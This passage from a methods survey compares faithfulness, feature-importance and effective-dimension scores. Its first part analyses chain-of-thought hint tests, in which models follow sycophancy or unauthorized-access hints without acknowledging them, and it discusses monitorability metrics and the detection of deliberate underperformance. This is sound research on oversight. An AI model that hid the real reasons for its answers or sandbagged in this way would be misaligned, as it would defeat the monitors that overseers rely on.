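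- **The pipeline** accepts every regex match and has three language models vote on the remaining texts.
- **Sonnet** is a single language model, Claude Sonnet 4, that judges all the texts.

The overall faithfulness rates were 74.4% for regex, 82.6% for the pipeline and 69.7% for Sonnet.

The regex figure is unreliable. Young reports regex rates by model and by hint type for the same 10,276 cases. Weighted by the number of cases, the rates average 74.5% by model but 81.9% by hint type, so at least one set contains an error. The vote added either about eight percentage points to the regex rate or less than one, depending on which set is right. The counts for the other two judges are consistent (8,485 acceptances for the pipeline and 7,161 for Sonnet), so the comparison below uses only those.

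| What the hint claims | Cases | Pipeline | Sonnet | Same verdict | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor believes this answer (*sycophancy*) | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 56.5% | 0.06 |
| The model gave this answer before (*consistency*) | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 50.9% | 0.11 |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 70.7% | 0.36 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 80.8% | 0.42 |
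| Unauthorized access revealed this answer | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 82.3% | 0.35 |

*Cohen's κ* measures how much two judges agree beyond chance. It is 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict from their overall rates, and 1 if they always agree. For sycophancy hints, the judges' agreement barely exceeds chance. The pipeline accepted 883 of those texts that Sonnet did not, while Sonnet accepted only 2 that the pipeline did not.

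The choice of judge also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranks 1st of 12 under the pipeline (98.9%) but 7th under Sonnet (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from 9th (71.9%) to 3rd (81.0%). The correlation between the two rankings is 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.90. These shifts are too large to support the claim in Young's companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026), that the relative rankings are stable across the two judges.

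A model's overall faithfulness rate also depends on how often it follows each kind of hint. Suppose two models both acknowledge 53.9% of the sycophancy hints and 79.4% of the unauthorized-access hints that they follow. If the first follows 100 sycophancy hints and 300 unauthorized-access hints, its overall rate is 73%. If the second follows 300 sycophancy hints and 100 unauthorized-access hints, its overall rate is 60%.

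### Mention and dependence

Suppose a model writes that the professor suggested B and that careful analysis also leads to B. The pipeline accepts this text because the text mentions the hint. Sonnet rejects it because the text presents the analysis, not the hint, as the reason for the answer. Young calls these standards *mention* and *dependence* and considers both defensible.

Dependence suits the purpose of a hint test better than mention does. The model gave a different answer without the hint, so its claim that it "also" arrived at B by analysis is probably misleading. But if the model switched by chance, its account may be true, and Sonnet would be wrong to call it unfaithful. Mention can still be more useful for deciding which answers to investigate, since any reference to the professor marks an answer worth checking.

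The difference between mention and dependence explains the sycophancy results well, but it doesn't explain every disagreement. In the companion study, the pipeline's three voting models and Sonnet all got the same prompt, which asks whether the answer depends on the hint. Yet in 722 cases where regex found no match, the vote went against the text and Sonnet accepted it. Of those cases, 297 involved metadata hints. In one example of this kind, the model wrote that an answer fit the "expected format", which Sonnet took as an indirect reference to the metadata. The voters also saw at most 4,000 characters of each text, so they may have missed later references. Young had no human labels, so his data can't show which judge makes fewer mistakes.

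### Three rates for DeepSeek-R1

Chen and colleagues report a rate of 39% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Young's pipeline gives 94.8% for a model of the same name, and his Sonnet judge gives 74.8%. The judge alone accounts for the 20 points between Young's two rates, because the texts were the same. Much more differed between the two studies:

| | Chen and colleagues | Young |
|---|---|---|
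| Hint wording | Less explicit, with the grader hint given as Python code | More explicit, with the grader hint in plain English |
| Hint types | Six | Five of the same six, without a visual pattern |
| Questions | Drawn from the MMLU and GPQA tests | A different selection from the same tests |
| Model | An earlier version | A version served through OpenRouter, possibly updated |
| Judge | A Sonnet model with another prompt | The pipeline, and Sonnet 4 |
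| Chance switches | Corrected | Not corrected |

Young says the 39%, 74.8% and 94.8% rates measure different constructs. That explains only part of the difference, since more explicit hints and a newer model could also change what the model writes, regardless of the judge's standard. Under the four verdicts used for sparse autoencoder scores, Chen's rate and Young's are not comparable.

It is also unclear which hints the 39% covers, because Young's paper on judges gives it as a rate for sycophancy hints, while the companion study gives it as a rate across six hint types. Rates also depend on how cases are averaged. Across all 12 models, Sonnet's rate is 69.7% when every case counts equally, but 63.3% when every hint type counts equally. The latter would fall to 52.7% if the visual hint were counted as a sixth type that no model ever acknowledged.

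Faithfulness rates also depend on which text the judge read. Using simple keyword lists, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final responses that users see. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Some companies release only summaries of their models' reasoning, and a rate based on those summaries would apply to a third kind of text.

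### Which switches count

A hint test calculates the faithfulness rate over the questions on which the model switched to the hinted option, but not every switch is due to the hint. A model that ignores the hint and guesses at random among four options will switch to the hinted option on about 19% of questions (0.75 × 0.25), by missing it without the hint and picking it with the hint. The hint didn't influence these answers, but a judge who looks for an acknowledgement of it will count them as unfaithful.

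Chen and colleagues correct for switches that happen by chance. Luo and colleagues give the formula as the share of switches where the text acknowledges the hint, divided by a factor α between 0 and 1, with the result capped at 1. If α is the share of switches that the hint caused, and texts never acknowledge a hint that had no effect, dividing by α removes the chance switches from the denominator. For example, if 30% of the texts acknowledge the hint and α is 0.8, the corrected rate is 37.5%.

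Young counts the same kind of switch, from one run without the hint and one with it, but doesn't divide by α. He runs the models at temperature 0, which makes them choose the most probable next token and removes most of the random variation. But added text can still change the answer when two options are almost equally probable, even if the model doesn't treat the text as evidence. Zaman and Srivastava also don't correct for chance switches, and they choose each hint to differ from the model's first answer.

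The missing correction can't explain why Young's rates are higher. The correction divides by α, which can only raise a rate, so Chen's rate would be 39% or lower without it, and Young's rates would be at least as high with it.

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI estimate the hint's effect by sampling the model many times with and without it, rather than deciding whether it caused any particular switch. In their example, the model picks the hinted answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it, so the hint must account for at least (0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85 = 71% of the hinted answers. A *monitor* (a person or model that reads the output to detect some behaviour) gets the maximum sensitivity score if it flags at least that share, whichever samples it flags.

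This method can also go wrong when the hint has little effect. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the group's score for detecting deliberate underperformance had seemed to fall late in a training run, when most of the apparent underperformance was noise. The group now uses 60% of the samples to decide whether an effect is real and the rest to compute the score, and no longer reports a score for those late steps. Scores from before and after this change may differ for the same model.

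### Faithfulness and monitorability

Guan and colleagues call their measure *monitorability* rather than faithfulness. It is a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of a model's behaviour from the model's output, so it depends on both the text and the monitor. A faithful chain of thought in French is useless to a monitor that can't read French. Conversely, a model that skips "2 × 2 = 4" in a long multiplication has left out part of its computation, but any monitor that knows this fact can still follow the reasoning.

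Training can affect faithfulness and monitorability differently. Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three models to reason more briefly and compared 15 trained versions with the originals. Simulatability gain, their measure of faithfulness, fell significantly in 11 of the 15, while monitorability mostly held up except when the reasoning became very short. In most cases where simulatability gain fell, more than half of the drop came from the models answering less consistently, which no explanation could make up for. It would therefore be misleading to cite these results as evidence that shorter reasoning usually hides more.

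Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that neither faithfulness nor monitorability can substitute for the other. In one experiment, a monitor identified which answers had changed because of a hint from an authority. But a rule based only on the final answers did equally well, so the monitor's success was not evidence that the reasoning was faithful, or even that the monitor needed the reasoning.

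Guan and colleagues use one name, *g-mean²*, for a monitorability score that they compute in three ways. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of other cases that it does not flag.

| Type of test | Formula for g-mean² |
|---|---|
| The behaviour is visible in the outcome, such as cheating on an impossible task | Sensitivity × specificity |
| A correct answer requires a known step, such as a theorem | Sensitivity only |
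| A hint or other change influences the answer | Adjusted sensitivity × √(specificity with the change × specificity without it) |

A monitor that flags everything scores 0 by the first formula and 1 by the second. Guan and colleagues guard against this with separate examples that a good monitor should not flag, but the g-mean² for the known-step tests doesn't include them.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) cites Guan and colleagues for the metric but uses the plain product of sensitivity and specificity. It also treats monitorability as a property of the model, independent of the monitor's abilities. Suppose a monitor raises no false alarms and flags 60% of the hinted answers in the example above. If every hinted answer counts as a true case, the plain product is 0.60. Guan and colleagues' formula for hints divides the 60% by the required 71% and gives 0.85.

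## Comparing feature importance scores

A faithfulness score rates an explanation, whereas a feature importance score is often the explanation itself. Papers use the name for scores of at least four kinds of object. If a hospital trains a model to predict a disease from blood tests, "feature importance" could mean any of these:

- how much information a test carries about the disease, whichever model uses it
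- how much the trained model relies on that test
- how much the test contributed to one patient's predicted risk
- how much the output changes when researchers switch off a unit inside the model, which they also call a feature

A test can be informative even if the model ignores it, for example because another test carries the same information. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for computing importance scores, also considers scores for the *learner*, or training procedure. These scores describe how much the models that the learner produces from different samples tend to rely on a variable.

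### Five definitions

Many scores for input variables compare prediction errors. Write R(S) for the lowest average loss that any model could reach using only the variables in the set S, and v(S) = R(∅) − R(S) for the improvement over always predicting the same value. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, define four kinds of importance for variable j, one of p variables:

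| Importance | Formula |
|---|---|
| Marginal | v({j}) |
| Conditional | v(all variables) − v(all except j) |
| Shapley | Σ [s!(p − s − 1)! / p!] × [v(S and j) − v(S)], over every set S without j, where s is the size of S |
| Structural | 1 if the best prediction from all the variables depends on j, otherwise 0 |

The Shapley formula averages over every order of adding the variables, as in the credit example. All four kinds describe the data, so their formulas don't include a trained model.

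*Permutation importance* describes a trained model f. A researcher shuffles the values of variable j among the rows of the data, which breaks their link with everything else, and measures how much the average loss L rises:

permutation importance = E[L(Y, f(X with j shuffled))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and Y = X₁. The loss is squared error. The best prediction from X₂ alone is 0.8X₂, which leaves an error of 0.36, so v({X₂}) is 0.64. Predicting from X₁ leaves no error, so v({X₁}) and v({X₁, X₂}) are both 1.

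| Score | X₁ | X₂ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1 | 0.64 | How much does the variable help on its own? |
| Conditional | 0.36 | 0 | How much does it add to the other variable? |
| Shapley | 0.68 | 0.32 | What is its share of the total improvement? |
| Structural | 1 | 0 | Does the best prediction depend on it? |
| Permutation, for the model f = X₁ | 2 | 0 | How much worse does this model get without the right values? |

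If X₁ is an expensive blood test and X₂ is a cheap one, 0.64 is the relevant score for a clinic that can afford only the cheap test. If the clinic already runs the expensive test, the relevant score is 0, because the cheap test would add nothing.

The permutation importance of 2 is larger than the variance of Y because the model's predictions still depend on the shuffled values, which makes its error larger than if it always predicted the mean. The score also depends on the model. For the model f = 0.8X₂ on the same data, the permutation importance is 0 for X₁ and 1.28 for X₂.

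### When only the combination matters

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen give an example in which marginal importance misses every relevant variable. The outcome is Y = ZW plus noise, where Z and W are independent, and a third variable Q is a proxy that correlates with Z but does not affect Y. With a correlation of 0.8 and the same distributions as before, the scores are:

| Score | Z | W | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
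| Marginal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.36 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Structural | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Permutation, for the model f = ZW | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Knowing Z alone doesn't help, because W is as likely to be negative as positive. Q gets some Shapley importance because it helps anyone who knows W but not Z.

Researchers disagree about whether that 0.11 is a mistake. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, propose that a variable should get zero importance exactly when it adds nothing to the others. Shapley importance breaks this rule, and they fear this will lead scientists to false discoveries. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen reply that Shapley importance is meant to share credit with a proxy. The rule makes sense for choosing a minimal set of variables, but not for dividing credit among several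 measurements of the same property.

### A simulation with known answers

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tested how well different prediction methods recover each kind of importance. They were mainly interested in *tabular foundation models*, pretrained models that take labelled rows of a table as input and predict the missing labels without further training. They compared two of these, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, with elastic net, a linear method, and three methods based on boosted decision trees.

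They generated data from formulas, so they could calculate the true importances. Some variables affected the outcome, some were proxies, some came in partly redundant pairs, and 60% were irrelevant. The 48 scenarios combined two sample sizes (200 and 1,000), two numbers of variables (10 and 50), three correlations (0, 0.5 and 0.9) and four types of formula. They ran each scenario 50 times and matched each kind of importance with its own estimation method:

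- For marginal importance, they trained a model on one variable and compared it with a constant prediction.
- For conditional importance, they left out one variable, refitted the model and measured the rise in error. This is *leave-one-covariate-out*, or LOCO.
- For Shapley importance, they used SAGE, which divides a trained model's improvement over a constant prediction among the variables. It was too slow for 50 variables, so they ran it only with 10.

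| Result | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, share of the right variables found, nonlinear formulas | 0.942 | 0.912 | 0.774 to 0.845 |
| Marginal, error in relative size, nonlinear formulas | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.053 to 0.098 |
| Conditional, error in relative size, formulas with only interactions | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.044 to 0.058 |
| Shapley, rank correlation with the truth, nonlinear formulas | 0.803 | 0.812 | 0.788 to 0.816 |

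The foundation models clearly lead on marginal importance but barely lead on Shapley importance, and they do worse than other models in some settings. With 1,000 rows, 50 variables, a correlation of 0.9 and only interactions, LOCO found 67% and 57% of the right variables with the foundation models, compared with an average of 75% with boosted trees. Elastic net did well when the formula was linear or nearly so, and poorly otherwise.

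The foundation models' lead on marginal importance may come partly from the set-up. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tuned the boosted trees once, on all the variables, and reused those settings for the one-variable models, which probably made those models overfit. In the scenarios with only interactions, the true marginal importances are all zero, but the absolute estimates from boosted trees added up to between 1.7 and 6.5 times the variance of the outcome, compared with about 0.07 and 0.32 times for the foundation models. The researchers acknowledge that separate tuning could change the size of the gap.

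### What does permutation importance target?

A common view is that permutation importance measures marginal association, because shuffling a variable ignores how it relates to the others. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) defend a qualified version of this view in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*. They argue that no single score can reveal both marginal and conditional association, since a variable can have either without the other. They prove that a non-zero permutation importance implies a marginal association if the variable is independent of the other variables once the outcome is known. They conclude that the score is unsuitable for detecting conditional association.

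Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that the theoretical target is conditional. They treat the trained model as an estimate of the best possible predictor, and ask what the score would be for that predictor:

1. If a variable adds nothing to the others, the best predictor ignores it. Shuffling it then changes nothing, and the score is 0.
2. If the variable does add something, the best predictor's output varies with it. Shuffling then raises the loss, and the score is above 0.

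The argument assumes that no variable is an exact function of the others and, for numerical outcomes, that the noise is independent of the variables.

The earlier example supports both papers. X₂ has a marginal importance of 0.64, but its conditional importance and its permutation importance in the best model are both 0. Both papers also use an example in which Y is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. Knowing how one coin landed doesn't help predict Y, so each coin has a marginal importance of 0, but shuffling one coin's values makes a perfect model wrong half the time.

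However, the two scores agree only about which variables get zero. They can rank the rest differently because permutation importance doesn't account for how much of a variable's information is also available from the other variables. Suppose Y = X₁ + 0.7X₃, where X₃ is independent of the other variables and also has variance 1. In the best model, permutation importance is 2 for X₁ and 0.98 for X₃, but conditional importance is 0.36 for X₁ and 0.49 for X₃.

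Real models also differ from the best predictor, and shuffling can magnify the difference. In a simulation by Ewald and colleagues, X₁ and X₂ were almost identical and had neither a marginal nor a conditional association with the outcome. Their linear model still included the term 0.36X₁ − 0.36X₂, which stays close to zero as long as the two variables move together. Shuffling either variable separates them, and the term then adds about 0.26 to a squared error that was only 0.01, so both variables seemed important.

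The same simulation also produced a result that fits the conditional view. Permutation importance missed a variable that was almost a copy of another and was related to the outcome only through that other variable.

Both groups also used a data set on daily bike rentals. Ewald and colleagues found that permutation importance and LOCO ranked the variables differently, and warned that the top variables by permutation importance might not be associated with rentals. Reyero Lobo and colleagues found that permutation importance gave the variable "year" a score of zero, while marginal and Shapley methods did not. Nobody knows the true importance of "year", so their test with an artificial variable is more convincing. This variable correlated with the others but was irrelevant by design, and the scores followed the same pattern.

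Permutation importance is a poor measure of marginal importance. With a well-trained model, a score near zero suggests that a variable adds little to the others. A high score is harder to interpret when variables are nearly identical, because it may reflect the model's response to combinations of values that never occur. Reyero Lobo and colleagues know of no fully valid significance test for permutation importance, and a simple t-test can produce too many false positives when variables are highly correlated.

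### Choices that change the number

Even after a paper names the kind of importance, several details can still change the score.

One is how the researcher removes the variable. For the model f = X₁, which makes no errors on the original data, four methods give four values for the importance of X₁:

| Method | Importance of X₁ |
|---|---|
| Shuffle its values | 2 |
| Replace every value with the mean | 1 |
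| Redraw each value from those that are plausible given X₂ | 0.72 |
| Drop X₁ and train a new model on X₂ | 0.36 |

The 0.72 and the 0.36 can be converted into each other. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that, for squared error and the best possible predictors, redrawing gives twice the score of refitting, because the redrawn value adds random variation of its own. Averaging the predictions over 100 redraws almost removes the difference and gives 0.364. With real models the conversion is only approximate, and the group found that refitting scores varied more from run to run.

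Scores based on Shapley values depend on the background data used to fill in the variables treated as missing. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are both 1, so the model f = X₁ predicts 1, compared with an average prediction of 0. If the missing values come from the whole data set, X₁ gets all the credit for this prediction. If they come only from rows that resemble the known values, X₁ gets 0.6 and X₂ gets 0.4. If X₁ averages 0.5 in the background population instead of 0, its credit under the first method falls from 1 to 0.5.

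SAGE has the same two versions, and their names are confusing. "Marginal SAGE" gives X₂ a score of 0, which matches its conditional importance, while "conditional SAGE" gives it 0.32, its Shapley importance.

As with PGI and comprehensiveness, the score depends on whether researchers average signed or absolute values. Under the first method, the contribution of X₁ to each prediction equals the value of X₁, so the signed contributions average 0 and the absolute contributions average 0.80. According to Burk and colleagues, the popular R package vip reports the average absolute contribution, which is on the scale of the predictions. Permutation importance and SAGE are on the scale of the loss. Changing the outcome's unit from metres to centimetres therefore multiplies the average absolute contribution by 100 and scores based on squared error by 10,000.

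A feature's score can also depend on whether the researcher computes it on training data or test data. Suppose each patient has a random ID number, and a model predicts the outcome of the training patient with the nearest ID. If the outcomes are unrelated to the IDs and have variance 1, the model makes no errors on its training data, and shuffling the IDs raises the error to about 2. On new patients, the error is about 2 both before and after shuffling. The permutation importance of the ID is therefore about 2 on training data and 0 on test data. The training score correctly shows that the model memorized the IDs, but they don't help it predict outcomes for new patients.

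### Units inside a language model

Researchers also rank the units of sparse autoencoders by importance, usually to find the ones responsible for some behaviour. Many look for units whose activity varies with the behaviour across prompts, then change those units to try to change the behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that how a unit's activity varies with a behaviour generally does not determine the effect of changing that unit. For example, a model might hold two copies of a signal but use only the second to produce its output. The activity of the first copy would then predict the output perfectly, but changing it would have no effect.

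In one example, the model Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the unit that ranked first on an activity-based score barely changed that probability, but switching off the unit that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

The researchers chose that example after seeing the results, so their tests on four pairs of models and autoencoders are better evidence. They estimated a unit's effect by multiplying the planned change in its activity by the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a tiny change in that activity. When switching off a unit had any effect, this estimate got the direction right in 91 to 97% of cases. A regression of the output on the unit's activity got it right in only 17 to 35%.

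The regression did worse than chance partly because the researchers counted a prediction of no change as wrong. It used activity only at the last token, where many of the units were inactive. When the researchers raised a unit to five times its highest observed activity, the gradient's estimate was far off in most cases.

The choice of reference point affects importance scores, as it does for circuits. The forum post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this 1* tested how much one attention head contributes to the activity of an autoencoder unit. Replacing the head's output with zeros cut the unit's activity by 57%, but replacing it with its mean raised the activity by 7%. Before trying the mean, the writer had drafted an explanation of the head as the source of the unit's activity.

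#### Where researchers measure the effect

A unit can be active at dozens or hundreds of tokens, and researchers usually switch it off at the one where it is most active. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, points out that the location of the test therefore depends on the autoencoder. Two autoencoders can have nearly the same unit, but the unit may be most active at a different token in each, so comparing its importance across them mixes the effect of the autoencoder with the effect of the text.

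Noël first compared six autoencoders that Google had released for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, matching similar units between each pair. The matched units were most active at the same token in only 30 to 48% of cases, depending on the pair.

To measure how this affects the scores, Noël trained six autoencoders for each of two Gemma models. All six started from the same random values, so that a given unit meant roughly the same thing in each. They differed in one training choice, such as the learning rate. Noël scored a unit's importance by how much switching it off changed the model's next-token probabilities.

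| | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Two autoencoders choose the same token | 13.9% | 11.3% |
| Variance from autoencoders disagreeing about particular units, each at its own tokens | 7.6% | 11.9% |
| The same variance, all at shared tokens | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Reliability of the scores across autoencoders, own tokens | 0.738 | 0.634 |
| Reliability, shared tokens | 0.869 | 0.767 |

Reliability here is the expected squared correlation between scores from one set of autoencoders and scores from another. When the scores were measured at shared tokens, the disagreement was 0.0% for Gemma-2-2B and 2.4% for Gemma-3-1B, so much of the apparent disagreement about which units matter came from measuring at different tokens. The result is firmer for Gemma-2-2B, where the disagreement stayed at 0.0% under another reasonable rule for choosing the shared tokens, while for Gemma-3-1B it rose to 6.3%.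 The comparison covers only units that were active at the same token in all six autoencoders.

Testing on more text does not solve the problem. When Noël increased the amount of text sixteenfold, the share of Gemma-2-2B units with the same top token fell from 18.1% to 10.0%, because there were more tokens to choose from. Only one of the five earlier papers that Noël checked stated where it had measured the effect, and it used a single hand-picked token.

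The size of the intervention can also change the conclusion. Noël compared rarely active units in a trained autoencoder with similar units in a random one. The trained units' effects were typically 0.68 times as large as the random units' effects. When Noël divided each effect by the size of the change to the model's activity, the trained units' effects were 1.69 times as large. Both differences were statistically significant, so a paper could report that the trained units matter less or more depending on whether the effects were divided this way, which it might not mention.

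A ranking also depends on which units are eligible. *Massive activations* are a few extremely large values in a model's internal activity. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, switching off one of the 50 top-ranked units raised the loss by 0.0966 on average. When the researchers excluded units aligned with the direction in which the activity varies most, the average for the new top 50 was 0.0130. Across the autoencoders they tested, this exclusion removed less than 4% of the active units. The autoencoder and its reconstructions had not changed, so comparing "the 50 most important units" across papers also requires knowing each paper's rule for excluding units.

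## Comparing effective dimension scores

A layer of a language model may produce a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token, yet these vectors can vary mostly along a few directions. An *effective dimension* score estimates how many such directions there are, and it need not be a whole number. Researchers use these scores as evidence about how models work. Ratzon and Barak (2025), in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, found that networks trained to predict further ahead formed lower-dimensional representations. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, ran simulated experiments that compared how well 20 vision models predicted answers generated by one of them. The model that generated the answers had a smaller lead over the others when its effective dimensionality was high.

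The name covers at least five kinds of object, and the first of them alone has half a dozen formulas.

### Five kinds of object

| Object | What the score counts | Formula or procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of internal activity | Directions in which activation vectors vary | (Σλ)² / Σλ², or another formula for the same λ |
| Curved cloud of points | Coordinates needed to move around inside the cloud | Distances from each point to its nearest neighbours |
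| Weight matrix | Directions that the matrix passes on strongly | (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴ |
| Parameters that the data determine | Parameters that the data fix, rather than the penalty on large weights | Σ h / (h + α) |
| Training directions | Fewest random directions in which training still succeeds | Repeated training with more and more directions |

Each *eigenvalue* λ of the covariance matrix is the variance of the activity along one principal direction. Each *singular value* σ of a matrix measures how much the matrix stretches vectors along one of its main directions. The *participation ratio* is (Σλ)² / Σλ².

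Participation ratio and *intrinsic dimension* differ for points spaced evenly around a circle. The points vary equally in two directions, so their participation ratio is 2, but a single number, the angle, locates any of them, so their intrinsic dimension is 1. TwoNN, a common estimator of intrinsic dimension, divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. In d dimensions, this ratio exceeds x with probability 1/xᵈ, so ratios close to 1 suggest many dimensions. If the logarithm of the ratio averages 0.5, the estimated dimension is 1/0.5 = 2.

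*Intention Collapse* (2026) uses the participation ratio under the name "effective dimensionality". It compares the ratio's trends with those of TwoNN as a check for cases with far fewer examples than dimensions. Similar trends are some reassurance, but the two values can differ without either being wrong, as the circle shows.

Noise also distorts nearest-neighbour estimates, because it scatters nearby points in every direction. Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information and Task-Relevant Latent Dimensionality*, generated data from a few hidden variables and added noise to the observations. The estimates from TwoNN and a related method moved away from the number of hidden variables and towards the number of observed ones.

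A weight matrix's score describes what the matrix can pass on, regardless of the activity that reaches it. A matrix that leaves three directions unchanged scores 3, even if the activity passing through it varies almost entirely along one of them.

One score counts the parameters that the data determine. It adds up h/(h + α) over the directions in parameter space, where h is the curvature of the loss along a direction and α is the strength of the penalty on large weights. If α is 1, a direction with h = 9 counts as 0.9, because the data mostly determine the parameter's value, and a direction with h = 0.1 counts as 0.09. In *ridge regression*, which is linear regression with such a penalty, statisticians call the sum the *degrees of freedom*.

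Finding the fewest training directions takes four steps:

1. Choose random starting weights θ₀ and a random matrix P with d columns.
2. Set the network's weights to θ₀ + Pz, and train only the d numbers in z.
3. Repeat with a larger d until the network reaches a chosen share, such as 90%, of its normal performance.
4. Report the smallest d that succeeds.

Researchers also call this number "intrinsic dimension." It depends on the task and the chosen share, and no formula connects it to the intrinsic dimension of a set of activations.

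The participation ratio measures how widely a model's activity is spread across dimensions, and it depends on the dataset as well as the model. *Geometric Stability* (2026) reports that one family of vision models has a participation ratio of 98.98 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in 10 classes, and 227.85 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

### Eight values from one spectrum

Suppose the covariance eigenvalues of some activity are 8, 1 and 1. The singular values of the centred data are proportional to the square roots of these, 2.83, 1 and 1, and the constant factor cancels in the formulas below.

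| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | (8 + 1 + 1) / 8 | 1.25 |
| Participation ratio | (8 + 1 + 1)² / (8² + 1² + 1²) | 1.52 |
| Exponential of entropy | exp(−0.8 ln 0.8 − 2 × 0.1 ln 0.1) | 1.89 |
| Ridge degrees of freedom, penalty 1 | 8/9 + 1/2 + 1/2 | 1.89 |
| Components for 90% of the variance | 8 + 1 = 9 out of 10 | 2 |
| Participation ratio of singular values | (2.83 + 1 + 1)² / (8 + 1 + 1) | 2.33 |
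| Exponential of entropy of singular values | The entropy formula with shares 0.59, 0.21 and 0.21 | 2.63 |
| Rank | Number of eigenvalues above zero | 3 |

The *stable rank* is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue, so it does not depend on how the remaining variance is divided. For example, eigenvalues of 8, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.25, as do eigenvalues of 8 and 2.

The participation ratio and the entropy measure both use the shares of the variance, p, which are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The participation ratio equals 1/Σp². Balduzzi (2026) points out in *Differential Functionalism* that Σp² is the probability that two random draws, weighted by the shares, pick the same direction. Squaring greatly shrinks small shares, so the two minor directions contribute only 0.02 of the sum of 0.66, whereas entropy gives them much more weight.

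Using singular values reduces the ratio of the largest direction to the others from 8:1 to 2.83:1. The spectrum then looks more even, so both scores rise.

The number of components depends on the variance threshold and would be 1 for 80% and 3 for 95%. The rank counts every direction with nonzero variance, so an eigenvalue of 0.0001 would raise it to 4.

The near match between the entropy measure (1.895) and the ridge degrees of freedom (1.889) is a coincidence, because the degrees of freedom depend on the penalty. They would be 2.81 with a penalty of 0.1 and 0.63 with a penalty of 10. They also depend on the units. Multiplying all the activity by 10 raises them from 1.89 to 2.98 and leaves the other seven scores unchanged.

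#### Why the participation ratio never exceeds the entropy measure

The proof needs only one fact about logarithms:

1. Σp² is an average of the shares, weighted by the shares themselves. Here it is 0.66.
2. The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, because the curve of the logarithm bends downwards. So ln Σp² ≥ Σ p ln p. Here −0.42 is above −0.64.
3. Reversing the signs and taking exponentials gives 1/Σp² ≤ exp(−Σ p ln p), which is the result.

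The two sides are equal only when all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal. Similar arguments put five of the scores in a fixed order for every spectrum:

stable rank ≤ participation ratio ≤ exponential of entropy ≤ participation ratio of singular values ≤ rank

The participation ratio of a spectrum is never higher than its entropy measure. If a paper reports a higher participation ratio for the same activity, the two scores must come from different spectra, or one of them is wrong.

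### What "effective rank" and "participation ratio" refer to

Balduzzi defines *effective rank* as (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴ and adds that it "is also called the participation ratio". *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model*, also from 2026, gives separate formulas for effective rank, participation ratio and stable rank, and defines effective rank as the entropy measure. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues also report effective rank and participation ratio separately in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026), effective rank is the number of components that hold 95% of the total. For the eigenvalues 8, 1 and 1, effective rank is 1.52 by Balduzzi's formula, 1.89 by the entropy measure and 3 by the 95% threshold.

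Roy and Vetterli's *The Effective Rank* (2007) gave the original definition of effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of a matrix's singular values, normalised to sum to 1. The definition applies to any matrix, so the result depends on which one is used. It is 2.63 for the matrix of activity, with one row per input, and 1.89 for the covariance matrix, whose singular values are its eigenvalues. *NeuroLens* (2026) and the GRPO paper use covariance eigenvalues, while *Attention by Synchronization in Coupled Oscillator Networks* (2026) uses the singular values of attention matrices and gets about 40. All three are consistent with the original definition, so a reader can't tell from a citation of Roy and Vetterli which spectrum a paper used.

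Roy and Vetterli's own interpretation supports using the eigenvalue version to measure the spread of activity. They consider products of the entries of many independent random vectors and ask how many coefficients a good approximation needs. That number, averaged per vector, is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues of the vectors' covariance matrix. For activity with eigenvalues 8, 1 and 1, it is 1.89.

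The participation ratio has the same ambiguity, since it can be computed from singular values or their squares. Ratzon and Barak apply it to covariance eigenvalues for activity and to squared singular values for weight matrices, which treats activity and weights alike. But for a regression matrix in their main text, they use unsquared singular values because these give the simplest expression.

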